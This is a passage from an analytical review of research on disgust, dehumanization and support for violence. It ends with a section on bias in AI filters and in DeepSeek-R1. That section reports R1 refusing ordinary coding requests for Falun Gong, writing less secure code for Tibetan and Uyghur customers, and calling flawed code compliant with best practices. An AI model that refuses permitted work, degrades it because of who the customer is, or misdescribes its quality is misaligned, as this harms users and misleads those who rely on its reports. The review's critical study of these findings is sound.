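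This explanation also predicts the small negative direct effect. Suppose two people have the same disgust score, but one is much more afraid of germs. That person's score probably comes more from fear of germs and less from hostility, so they should dehumanize Chinese people less.

Landry and colleagues also tested the model with disgust and dehumanization in reverse order, so that fear of germs led to dehumanization and then to disgust. The indirect effect was no longer significant, which counts against that sequence. Fear of germs and dehumanization could still each increase disgust separately.

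A later review gives more reason to doubt the role of disease. *A meta-analysis of perceived infectability, germ aversion, disgust and outgroup perceptions* (Howard, Davis and Serviss, 2026) combined the results of 74 sources. It separated two traits that the disease questionnaire in the survey of Americans had added together. Perceived infectability is the belief that one catches illnesses easily, and germ aversion is discomfort with things like the chewed pencil. People high in perceived infectability felt slightly more disgust, but the trait was not significantly related to negative views of outgroups, either directly or through disgust. Germ aversion was more closely related to both disgust and negative views of outgroups.

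The theory predicts that people who feel vulnerable to infection will be the most wary of outsiders, so this result is strong evidence against that part of it. The germ aversion result supports the theory less than it might seem to, because a question about a chewed pencil is close to a question about disgust.

### Other groups and a reminder of COVID-19

Landry and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten other groups in two samples totaling 467 Americans. Each participant saw pictures of five groups and rated how well traits such as "lacking self-restraint, like animals" described each group. The indirect effect was significant for nine of the ten groups and ranged from 0.11 for disfigured people and heroin addicts to 0.18 for Mexican immigrants.

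The exception was homeless people, whom Harris and Fiske had chosen as a typical target of disgust. Participants who felt more disgust toward homeless people did dehumanize them more, with a correlation of 0.44. But disgust was no longer a significant predictor when the analysis controlled for general prejudice and the other variables. The models for all ten groups also left out anger and fear, the other predictors that Giner-Sorolla and Russell had found.

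The overall correlation between disease sensitivity and dehumanization was again inconsistent, strongly positive for gay people and Muslims but negative for child molesters. A general mechanism for avoiding infection does not obviously explain why people with more fear of contamination would dehumanize child molesters less.

In a final experiment, 574 Americans were randomly assigned to watch a slideshow about how COVID-19 spreads or one about accidents such as burns and broken glass. The COVID-19 slideshow did not significantly change average disgust toward immigrants, dehumanization of them or attitudes toward immigration, but it did make the link between disease sensitivity and disgust toward immigrants stronger. Each extra point of disease sensitivity went with 0.56 points more disgust after the COVID-19 slideshow, compared with a nonsignificant 0.17 points after the accident slideshow.

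Landry and colleagues interpret this as a behavioral immune system that becomes more active when disease is a threat. But if the relationship becomes steeper while the average stays the same, disgust must rise for some people and fall for others. A person one point above average in disease sensitivity would report about 0.39 points more disgust after the COVID-19 slideshow than after the other one, and a person one point below would report about 0.39 points less. The theory explains the rise, but not why a reminder of a dangerous virus would make anyone less disgusted.

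Among people who saw the COVID-19 slideshow, disease sensitivity was linked to hostility toward immigrants more strongly through disgust alone than through disgust and then dehumanization. Each point of disease sensitivity went with 0.56 points more disgust, and each point of disgust went directly with 0.60 points more hostility on a seven-point scale. The route through disgust alone therefore added about 0.34 points of hostility (0.56 × 0.60) for each point of disease sensitivity, while the route that included dehumanization added 0.02. If these figures reflect causes, disgust can make people more hostile toward immigrants even when dehumanization contributes very little.

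The order of the questions is another reason for caution. Participants first gave their opinions on immigration, then rated how evolved immigrants were, and reported their disgust last. This reverses the sequence in the model, and people may have adjusted their later answers to fit their earlier ones.

### Attitudes during the pandemic

Two years of COVID-19 deaths and lockdowns were a stronger reminder of disease than a slideshow. *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Fan, Tybur and Van Lange, 2024) surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times between May 2020 and June 2022. Each time, participants read about a male immigrant from one of 25 countries and said how they felt about people like him moving to the Netherlands. They also answered questions about avoiding disease and rated how disgusting they found things such as stepping in dog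 feces.

| Survey | Participants | Average concern about disease (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 1,011 | 5.00 |
| February 2021 | 724 | 5.03 |
| October 2021 | 558 | 4.30 |
| June 2022 | 537 | 3.91 |

Concern about disease fell by more than a point, but attitudes toward immigrants did not change significantly. The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as about 0.08 standard deviations between the first and last surveys.

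Fan and colleagues surveyed the same people several times, so they could also track changes within each person. When a participant's concern about disease rose or fell, their attitude toward immigrants did not change with it (the estimate was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03). Nor did it change with their disgust sensitivity. People who were generally more easily disgusted did have slightly more negative attitudes, with a coefficient of −0.07. This suggests that a lasting difference between people, perhaps in personality or upbringing, explains the association better than the current danger of infection does.

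Fan and colleagues had no data from before the pandemic. If hostility had jumped in early 2020 and stayed high for two years, their surveys would have missed the increase. They cite another Dutch study that found no more prejudice against immigrants in May 2020 than in 2017, which makes such a jump less likely. The pandemic could also have led a small number of people to attack or harass foreigners without noticeably changing average attitudes.

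Meleady and Hodson (2022), in *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*, surveyed 912 White British adults in February 2021 and 738 of them again about two months later, after half of the country's adults had received a vaccine dose. Anxiety about COVID-19 fell from 57 to 51 on a 100-point scale, and comfort with contact such as shaking an immigrant's hand or sitting next to one on a bus rose from 4.48 to 5.48 on a seven-point scale. Those whose anxiety fell most tended to gain the most comfort, although the correlation was weak. Scores on a measure of prejudice did not change.

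Meleady and Hodson did not ask how comfortable participants were sitting next to other White British people. By April 2021 many participants may have felt safer sitting next to anyone, so the change may have had nothing to do with immigrants. *Disease Salience Effects on Desire for Affiliation With In-Group and Out-Group Members* (2020) provides better evidence of a difference between groups. Participants who had been thinking about a disease threat believed that outgroup members posed a greater infection risk than members of their own group. Both this belief and disgust helped explain why they wanted to avoid the outgroup.

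Avoiding people because they might be infectious is different from thinking less of them. The pandemic studies therefore provide some evidence that disease threats make people keep their distance from outgroups, but little evidence that such threats lower an outgroup's moral standing.

### Germs or foreign customs

If disgust-prone people are more hostile to immigrants, they may be reacting to immigrants' customs rather than to germs from abroad. Karinen, Molho and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *Disgust sensitivity and opposition to immigration*. Easily disgusted people should object most to an immigrant who spends a lot of time with locals if they fear foreign germs, and to one who doesn't adopt local customs if they dislike foreign ones.

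Karinen and colleagues randomly assigned 975 people to read about an immigrant who had much or little contact with locals and who did or did not adopt their customs. Participants who were more easily disgusted were more hostile to the immigrant only when he kept his own customs. The amount of contact did not affect the relationship between disgust and hostility.

This result favors the explanation based on customs, but the descriptions did not fully separate it from the explanation based on germs. In a pilot study with 162 Americans, readers assumed that an immigrant who spent time with locals had picked up some of their customs. More contact could therefore have made easily disgusted readers more worried about germs but less worried about customs, and the two effects could have canceled out. Readers also assumed that an immigrant who kept his own customs followed different hygiene and food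 preparation practices. Supporters of the customs explanation argue that such practices developed partly to protect people from disease, so disease may still matter in their explanation, but because of what immigrants do rather than where they come from.

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison in their Dutch surveys. An immigrant who rejected Dutch norms was rated 3.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.29 for one who embraced them. This was by far the largest effect in the study, and the cultural distance of the immigrant's home country hardly mattered. But rejecting Dutch norms didn't lower ratings significantly more among easily disgusted people. The surveys therefore confirm that people dislike immigrants who reject local norms, but they don't support Karinen and colleagues' claim that this explains the connection with disgust.

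In *Body odour disgust sensitivity is associated with xenophobia*, Zakrzewska, Challma and colleagues (2023) looked for the same connection in nine countries: Canada, Chile, Hong Kong, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The 6,836 participants rated how disgusting they found smells such as that of a stranger's feet. They also read about refugees from Drashnea, an invented country, and rated their attitude to the refugees and how similar they thought the refugees' food, hygiene and sanitary practices were to their own.

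People who were one standard deviation more disgusted by body odor were 0.19 standard deviations more hostile to the refugees. The belief that the refugees' practices were different accounted for 0.08 of this, general opposition to immigration accounted for another 0.08, and the remaining 0.03 was direct. The association was strongest in Canada and absent in Kenya. One question in the measure of hostility asked whether the refugees would bring health problems, so a person worried about disease could have scored as more hostile for that reason alone.

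An experiment within the study provided a stronger test of whether unfamiliar practices cause hostility. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that Drashnea was in Eastern Africa, and the other half read that it was in Eastern Europe. Participants rated the African refugees' practices as more different from their own (6.63 against 5.95 on a ten-point scale), but hostility to the two groups was nearly the same (5.24 against 5.05). Zakrzewska and colleagues concluded that the refugees' origin had not affected hostility, and suggested that participants may have seen both groups as too different for the gap between them to matter. The experiment therefore gives little support to the part of their explanation that says unfamiliar practices cause hostility.

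### Healthcare workers

Nurses and doctors meet sick people every day, which might reduce their disgust at disease and any bias that depends on it. Makhanova, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Pathogen disgust is associated with interpersonal bias among healthcare professionals*, surveyed 210 healthcare professionals and 107 people in other occupations during the pandemic. The healthcare professionals were less disgusted by possible sources of infection, scoring 4.32 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.68 for the others. Those who saw contagious patients more often were less disgusted still. The work may reduce disgust, or people who are hard to disgust may choose it.

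Participants also rated the Krasneeans, an invented group of immigrants from Central Africa. The healthcare professionals' average ratings were no more favorable than those of the other participants. Across the whole sample, people who were one standard deviation higher in disgust rated the Krasneeans 0.27 points more unclean and 0.14 points less likeable on seven-point scales. These associations did not differ significantly between the professionals and the others. Disgust was also associated with seeing the Krasneeans as hostile, but only among people outside healthcare. It did not predict whether participants would let the Krasneeans into the United States, although only 37 people would have refused.

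Makhanova and colleagues did not ask participants to rate Americans, so people who are easily disgusted may think everyone is less clean, not only immigrants. They suggest that disgust may contribute to worse medical care for immigrants, but they did not measure care.

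## Whether dehumanization leads people to support violence

People who commit massacres often compare their victims to vermin, so psychologists have long suspected that dehumanization makes violence easier. But the killers usually hate their victims too, so it is hard to tell whether dehumanization contributes anything beyond the hatred. Most researchers studying this third link, from lower standing to worse treatment, try to separate the effects of the two.

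### Electric shocks for an "animalistic" group

The psychologist Albert Bandura and two colleagues ran the classic experiment in 1975. They asked students to supervise a group of decision makers and punish its bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing the strength themselves. Beforehand, the students overheard an assistant talking about the group. Some heard that its members were perceptive and understanding, some heard a neutral description, and others heard that they were a rotten, animalistic bunch. The students who heard the animalistic description gave the strongest shocks. The shocks were not real, but the students believed they were, so the experiment measured what people did and not just what they approved of.

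The word "rotten" is a problem because it gave the students a reason to dislike the group as well as to dehumanize it. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization on Support for Intergroup Violence*, point out that Bandura's team did not account for dislike, which may explain the stronger shocks. A third description that called the group rotten without mentioning animals would have helped test this. If students had given that group equally strong shocks, the comparison with animals would have had no additional effect.

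The students also had two reasons to give a shock, to punish a bad decision and to encourage better ones. Later researchers found that dehumanization may affect these two kinds of harm differently.

### Victims as bad human beings

People who persecute a group often accuse it of things that only humans can do. Over (2021) notes in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* that Nazi writers called Jews swindlers, thieves and deceivers in the same texts that called them parasites and worms. To make these accusations, the writers must have recognized their victims as human in at least some respects.

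Over argues that such human qualities can put people in danger. White mobs in the United States often presented the lynching of Black people as justice, which makes sense only if the victim could be guilty of something. Torturers humiliate prisoners and force them to watch others die, which people don't do to rats. Conversely, people think babies and pets lack reason and refinement, yet care for them devotedly. In Britain, the main animal welfare charity receives much more in donations than the best-known charity for homeless people.

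On this account, animal names are just efficient insults. Calling people "lice" presents them as a threat, as "the enemy" does, but also as dirty, low in status and all alike. The insult makes listeners dislike the group, and the dislike leads to harm, even if listeners don't believe the group's members are less than human.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, call this critique an attack on a straw man. They say psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree, in which people see some humans as lesser humans, not literally as animals. Someone can therefore think a group is cunning and still dehumanize it. They add that kindness to pets doesn't count against the theory, which concerns how people rank other people.

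Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, make a similar reply by comparing "human" with other everyday categories. People judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. A penguin is a bird, but not a typical one. People may likewise recognize a ruthless criminal as human but see him as a poor example because he seems to have no conscience.

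Giner-Sorolla and colleagues also accept part of the critique. They agree that many researchers have assumed, without testing it, that seeing a humanlike mind in someone is enough to arouse moral concern. They also agree that such a mind may not be necessary for that concern, since people care for babies. They propose that when people think a group lacks some emotion, researchers should call this dehumanization only if those people are also reluctant to count the group as human.

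Treating dehumanization as a matter of degree accounts for most of the counterexamples, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a group can be seen as cunning and still be dehumanized, researchers need to say in advance which findings would show that it is not dehumanized. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over asks for this and proposes counting both animal comparisons and accusations that could only be made against humans in propaganda. The count of disease metaphors in Nazi documents could not provide such a test, because it covered only passages that researchers had already marked as dehumanizing.

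### Kind and unkind emotions

The argument about bad human traits led researchers to test infrahumanization directly. The unpleasant human emotions in earlier studies, such as guilt, were mostly ones that considerate people feel.

*Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) included emotions that are both uniquely human and unkind. First, 60 people rated 54 emotion words on how uniquely human, pleasant, and kind or unkind to others each emotion was. Then 1,690 people, 130 in each of 13 experiments, rated how strongly members of their own group and of an outgroup felt various emotions.

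The first six experiments used the usual kind of word list, in which the unpleasant human emotions were disillusion, regret, melancholy and remorse. The outgroups were Muslims (rated by Christians), criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored social distancing rules, and climate change deniers. The results partly matched the theory. Participants thought four of the outgroups, including Muslims and child molesters, felt both pleasant and unpleasant human emotions less strongly than their own group did, but they thought the same of some emotions people share with animals.

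The next six experiments used the same groups but sorted the emotions by kindness. The last one divided strangers into arbitrary groups with a dot-counting task, so nobody had a prior reason to dislike the outgroup. The table shows the results of these seven experiments.

| Emotions | Which group participants thought felt them more |
|---|---|
| Human and kind (nostalgia, optimism, humility, hope) | Own group in all seven |
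| Human and unkind (arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt, scorn) | Outgroup in all seven |
| Shared with animals and kind (such as love) | Own group in all seven |
| Shared with animals and unkind (such as anger) | Outgroup in five, no difference in two |

Participants attributed more arrogance and scorn to outgroups than to their own group, as we would expect if they simply preferred their own group. If they denied outgroups human emotions, the first two rows would match. The finding is strong evidence against infrahumanization, at least when researchers measure it with emotion words.

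The 13 experiments don't clearly count against blatant dehumanization, because in all of them participants also rated the outgroup as less evolved than their own group on the Ascent of Man scale, even when the groups were arbitrary. The scale may also measure dislike, or people may openly rate a group as less human without denying it any particular emotion. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to test whether the ratings predict anything that dislike doesn't.

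### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguish two reasons for hurting someone. In instrumental violence, the person wants something else, such as money or cheap goods, and accepts the victim's suffering as a side effect. In moral violence, the person believes the victim deserves to suffer.

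Rai and colleagues' theory predicts that dehumanization should make only instrumental violence easier. A robber who doesn't think of the victim as having feelings has less reason to hold back. But someone who wants revenge needs a victim who chose to do wrong, can feel pain, and will understand why they are being hurt. The researchers therefore measured dehumanization by asking how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. They did not ask about animals or about how evolved anyone was.

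In one experiment, 187 Americans rated how much they approved of several practices and then rated the minds of those affected. People who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (r = −0.39). Approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers was almost unrelated to how much of a mind people saw in them (r = −0.01). However, half of the measure behind the first correlation concerned animals, and judging that an animal has a limited mind is not dehumanization.

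The second experiment avoided this problem by asking 101 people about a single practice, military drone strikes. Half considered strikes that also killed innocent Iraqi civilians, and half considered strikes that killed ISIS terrorists. The less of a mind people saw in the civilians, the more they approved of the strikes (a correlation of −0.34), but how much of a mind they saw in the terrorists was not significantly related to their approval (0.11).

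The third experiment varied the description of the victim, so it could test cause and effect. Rai and colleagues asked 363 people to imagine that they could secretly break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined receiving $2 million for it, while others read that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The description called the stranger either "a man" or John, a 29-year-old with brown hair who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Participants rated their willingness to break the thumb from 1 to 7.

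| Reason for breaking his thumb | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| Recruiting women into prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The difference was significant for money but not for punishment. However, the claim that dehumanization affects one motive and not the other depends on comparing the two effects, and that comparison was not significant (*p* = 0.086). The descriptions may also have changed how much sympathy people felt without dehumanizing the victim. A man described without a name is still described as a man, and people may simply feel more for a victim they know something about.

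The fourth experiment tested the reverse, whether imagining harming someone leads people to dehumanize him. Of 352 people, some imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for enjoying other people's suffering. Those who imagined doing it for money then rated him as less human than people who had not imagined hurting him did (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Imagining the punishment did not lower the rating. In the fifth experiment, with 362 people, the stranger was asleep. Those who imagined punishing him rated him as more human than those who did not (3.60 against 2.98), while imagining the same act for money made no significant difference.

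These two experiments complicate the third link. Shoppers who buy cheap clothes may come to think less of the people who made them in order to ease their own consciences. Dehumanization would then follow the harm and help excuse it, but the correlation in the first experiment would be the same.

FORRT's public record of replications lists one attempt to repeat the research in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Holzmeister and colleagues carried it out in 2024 and it succeeded, so the original result is less likely to be a fluke. But a replication can't show that leaving out a man's name dehumanizes him, or that people would really break a thumb.

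### Whether dehumanization adds anything to dislike

Landry and colleagues, led by the psychologist who also led the 2020 survey about Chinese people, tried to separate blatant dehumanization from dislike. They combined existing studies, surveyed people in several conflicts, and ran an experiment.

Their meta-analysis covered 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Across these studies, dehumanization had a correlation of 0.35 with support for violence, while dislike had a correlation of only 0.16. The correlation between dehumanization and dislike was 0.40, so part of the first figure could really be due to dislike. A regression shows how much of the link remains when dislike is held constant. With only two predictors, standard formulas give the separate effects:

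dehumanization: (0.35 − 0.16 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.34

dislike: (0.16 − 0.35 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ 0.02

Landry and colleagues used a more elaborate method and got 0.30 for dehumanization and 0.04 for dislike. Only the result for dehumanization was significantly different from zero, and it held when they controlled for aggressive personality, political ideology and other traits one at a time.

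This answer depends on how the studies measured dislike. In 63% of cases they used a general measure, such as how warm or cold a person felt toward a group, and these measures had a correlation of just 0.09 with support for violence. The correlation was 0.25 for intense emotions such as anger and 0.33 for prejudiced attitudes, the latter almost the same as for dehumanization. If every study had measured prejudice, and its correlation with dehumanization were still 0.40, the same formulas would give about 0.26 for dehumanization and 0.23 for prejudice, so dehumanization would still matter, but hardly more than prejudice.

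Almost half of the sources (41 of 88) were data sets from the team's own earlier work, although the correlations remained when the team left out its unpublished data. Nearly all the results came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

### Surveys during wars and religious conflict

To address these weaknesses, Landry and colleagues surveyed 3,773 people in 2023 and 2024. Participants used the Ascent of Man scale and rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that the group did not seem truly human. They also reported how cold they felt toward the group, how much contempt, anger, disgust and hatred they felt, and how immoral and stupid they thought its members were. The last column of the table shows how strongly dehumanization predicted support for violence with these feelings and judgments held constant.

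| Sample | Group rated | Kind of violence | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 Americans | Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists, pedophiles | Executing or annihilating them | 0.36 |
| 548 Russians | Ukrainians | War crimes | 0.25 |
| 534 Ukrainians | Russians | War crimes | 0.40 |
| 900 Jewish Israelis | Palestinians | Genocidal violence | 0.31 |
| 426 Palestinians | Israelis | Genocidal violence | 0.35 |
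| 484 Indian Hindus | Muslims | Killing Muslim extremists | 0.14 |
| 485 Indian Muslims | Hindus | Killing Hindu extremists | 0.25 |

Among Ukrainians who dislike Russians equally, a person one standard deviation higher in dehumanization would be 0.40 standard deviations higher in support for war crimes. Dehumanization was a significantly stronger predictor than the other variable in 69% of comparisons, and the rest showed no significant difference. The Palestinian result is the least secure because 83% of those who began that survey dropped out.

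The surveys make it much less likely that people who call a group less than human are only expressing dislike, but they don't show that dehumanization causes support for violence. A Ukrainian whose brother died in the war may see Russians as subhuman and also want revenge, without either attitude causing the other. Violent events can change how people see a whole group. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* describes an American study in which people surveyed just after the Boston Marathon bombing rated Arabs nearly 16 points lower than Americans on average. Six months later, the gap had returned to about its level before the bombing. Those who dehumanized Arabs more after the bombing were more likely to support drone strikes in the Middle East, but anger at the attack could explain both.

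Landry and colleagues also asked the roughly 35% of participants who had rated a group at 70 or below out of 100 whether they meant it literally. (A programming error left the Palestinians out of this part.) Of those asked, 59% said they believed the group was in some sense truly less than human, and 41% said they had been expressing some other attitude. About one participant in five therefore claimed to dehumanize the group literally. These participants scored 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for violence, with dehumanization scores and dislike held constant.

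This is the best evidence against the view that animal comparisons are only insults. But "in some sense" is loose enough to cover someone who means only that a murderer behaves inhumanly. The question also came after participants had given their rating, so some may have stood by it to seem consistent.

### An attempt to humanize Russian soldiers

In the experiment, Landry and colleagues tried to reduce dehumanization, because creating it would have been hard to justify ethically. They randomly assigned 341 of 753 Americans to read a news article about Russian soldiers who had refused orders to advance or regretted the invasion of Ukraine, and to watch videos of soldiers expressing guilt. The other 412 saw nothing. All participants then rated Russian soldiers and said whether they would support Ukrainians committing war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

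The article and videos reduced dehumanization by 0.48 standard deviations and support for war crimes by 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. They also reduced every measure of dislike, so the experiment did not hold dislike constant. To separate dehumanization from dislike, the researchers used a mediation analysis like the one for the Monroes, but with five simultaneous mediators: dehumanization, coldness, intense negative emotions, the belief that the soldiers were immoral, and the belief that they were stupid.

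The total effect on support for war crimes was −0.33, and dehumanization accounted for −0.24 of it, more than any form of dislike. But the experimenters randomly assigned the videos, not the dehumanization, so this analysis can't prove causation either. Oddly, with the other mediators held constant, people who felt less cold toward the soldiers tended to support war crimes more. This can happen when mediators overlap so much that it is hard to separate their effects in a regression.

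The material could also have reduced support for war crimes more simply, by making the soldiers seem less guilty. Someone who learns that a soldier refused to attack has good reason to think he doesn't deserve execution, whatever they think of his humanity. A better control group might have read about soldiers who love their children but carry out their orders without regret, since those soldiers would seem human but no less guilty.

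### Two ways in which dehumanization could lead to harm

People might want to punish many of the groups in these surveys, such as terrorists and enemy soldiers. In the meta-analysis, the link between dehumanization and support for violence was strongest for wartime enemies and people who had broken moral norms. Rai and colleagues, however, found no link for such targets. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If participants in their first two experiments were divided equally between conditions, the 95% confidence intervals for the punishment results exclude a link as strong as the 0.35 in the meta-analysis, but not a weak one.

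Landry and colleagues offer a better explanation, that the two teams measured different things. Someone who calls Russian soldiers subhuman may still believe they can plan an attack and feel pain. In written explanations, people who said they meant their low ratings literally were more likely to describe the group as depraved and used more words related to impurity. For them, "less than human" may mean "evil" or "unclean". That belief could give people a reason to punish the group, whereas failing to notice someone's mind only removes a reason not to harm them.

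The survey also combined the two kinds of harm by averaging Russian and Ukrainian participants' answers to questions about each. Executing captured soldiers is mainly punishment, while supporting the bombing of a city even if many civilians die means accepting their deaths in order to win. Separate results could show whether blatant dehumanization predicts support for both kinds of harm equally well.

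Everyday mistreatment is usually closer to instrumental harm than to punishment. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats may have reduced ordinary Germans' sympathy more than it fueled Nazi officials' hatred. A letting agent who ignores an application from a homeless shelter is not trying to punish anyone. A language model could likewise do careless work for a group without any wish to punish it.

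Research on everyday treatment also has trouble separating dehumanization from dislike. In one study that Over discusses, people said they would be more likely to answer an email that began by expressing disappointment, a uniquely human emotion, than one that began with anger. The researchers concluded that people are more helpful to those who seem more human. But a disappointed stranger also seems nicer than an angry one, which could explain the result.

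### Support for violence and violence itself

Nearly all of these results concern what people say they would approve of or do. A participant who agrees that soldiers should execute prisoners takes no risk, hurts nobody and may never act on the opinion. Landry and colleagues call this a key limitation. Public approval can still matter, because governments at war depend on it, but whether approval leads to killing also depends on orders, weapons and opportunity.

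Few experiments have measured harmful behavior. *Denying Humanness to Others* reports two in which playing a violent video game made people dehumanize others more and behave more aggressively, and it attributes the aggression to the dehumanization. But a violent game might also make players angry or excited, which could increase aggression by itself. Webber (2014) argued in a doctoral thesis that earlier research left doubts about whether dehumanization causes violence and whether it affects observed behavior. Webber's experiments varied how humanlike insects seemed to participants and measured killing directly. This avoids relying on what participants say they would do, but killing an insect is very different from killing a person.

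## DeepSeek-R1's refusals and weaker code for groups censored in China

The earliest evidence that training can turn a group's name into a warning sign comes from toxicity filters, programs that score online comments for abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a filter that had learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If one comment in ten was toxic, the toxic share of comments containing the word was:

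(0.03 × 0.10) / 0.005 = 60%

The filter could therefore score well in training by treating the word itself as a sign of abuse, and it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that contained the word. Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding harmless text that used the same words.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that filters were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive when they were written in African American English. Part of the bias came from the people who had labeled the training examples. They called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect the writer was probably using.

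Chatbots can make a similar mistake by refusing harmless requests, and their refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of its user. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the biography described the user as young, female or Asian American.

Companies also use small filter models to control which requests their larger AI systems may answer. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compared how filters rated requests about China and similar requests about other places. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, three popular filters built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated the requests about China about 16 to 23 points higher. An OpenAI filter showed almost no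 gap. Leybovich's employer, Hirundo, makes a correction for this bias.

An aversive association must change behavior broadly, which none of these filters can show because each performs only one task. Writing software is a better test because the customer's identity usually has nothing to do with whether the code is secure.

### The CrowdStrike study

The best-known test of this kind is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

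The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They kept the tasks the same and wrote 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. Each version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Most then named a customer, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and one version had no customer. The researchers ran every task five times with each version, which gave 30,250 responses per model.

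CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led R1 to write significantly less secure code. With no customer named, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

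In one example, the researchers asked for a program to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt said the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data insecurely and wrote code that was not valid PHP, the language requested. It still described the result as following "PayPal's best practices".

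In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built sign-up and administration pages but no working login system, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws. This comparison is informal, because CrowdStrike does not report how many websites it examined, and it deliberately filled the Uyghur request with phrases that had caused trouble before.

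### Refusals for Falun Gong

R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always complied. This is the study's most secure finding, because the difference is too large to be due to chance and recognizing a refusal takes no expert judgment.

In some of these cases, R1 planned a full answer before refusing. One passage of its reasoning begins, "Falun Gong is a sensitive group. I should consider the ethical implications here." R1 then noted that helping might break a policy and decided to concentrate on the technical request. It often drafted system requirements and pieces of code at this stage, then gave the user a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". No outside filter was running, so the model must have learned to refuse in training.

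DeepSeek's own service can also block R1's answers with a filter outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1 through that service, and some returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Researchers who test R1 through the service can therefore mistake the filter's effects for something the model has learned.

Refusing to discuss a subject is also different from refusing to serve a customer. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 30.9% of prompts on topics sensitive in China, such as the persecution of Uyghurs, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4%. A developer who wants to comply with Chinese censorship law might intend those refusals. But a login page for Falun Gong contains no political opinion, and R1's refusals to code one are what we would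 expect if it had learned to refuse whenever the name appears.

The refusals could also reflect a rule against helping banned organizations, as R1's mention of a policy suggests. R1 could follow such a rule without any aversion to the groups. The rule would be a weaker explanation for worse treatment of Uyghurs, because they are an ethnic group, not a banned organization. CrowdStrike gives no refusal rate for Uyghur customers.

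### How much worse the code was

The share of programs that were vulnerable rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. CrowdStrike rounded the 43% up to "almost 50%" and wrote in its introduction that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws by "up to 50%". VentureBeat repeated that figure for prompts mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, although it describes the largest increase, not the typical one.

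Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses. If these were independent, the standard error of the Tibet figure would be:

√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

If the 19% figure also comes from 250 responses, its standard error is about 2.5 points. The difference then has a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 16 points.

But five runs of one task are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Suppose the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the standard error of the Tibet figure rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points. This is the relevant error for predicting how the model would do on new tasks. It is too large for comparing two prompts on the same 50 tasks, because a hard task raises both rates and much of its effect cancels out.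 Nobody can calculate the right margin unless CrowdStrike publishes its results for each task.

A bigger concern is that 27.2% seems to be the highest rate among many. Suppose that the customer made no difference and R1's true rate was 19% for all 121 versions. The measured rates would still vary by chance, and the highest of them would typically be about 2.6 standard errors above the average:

19 + 2.6 × 2.5 = 25.5%

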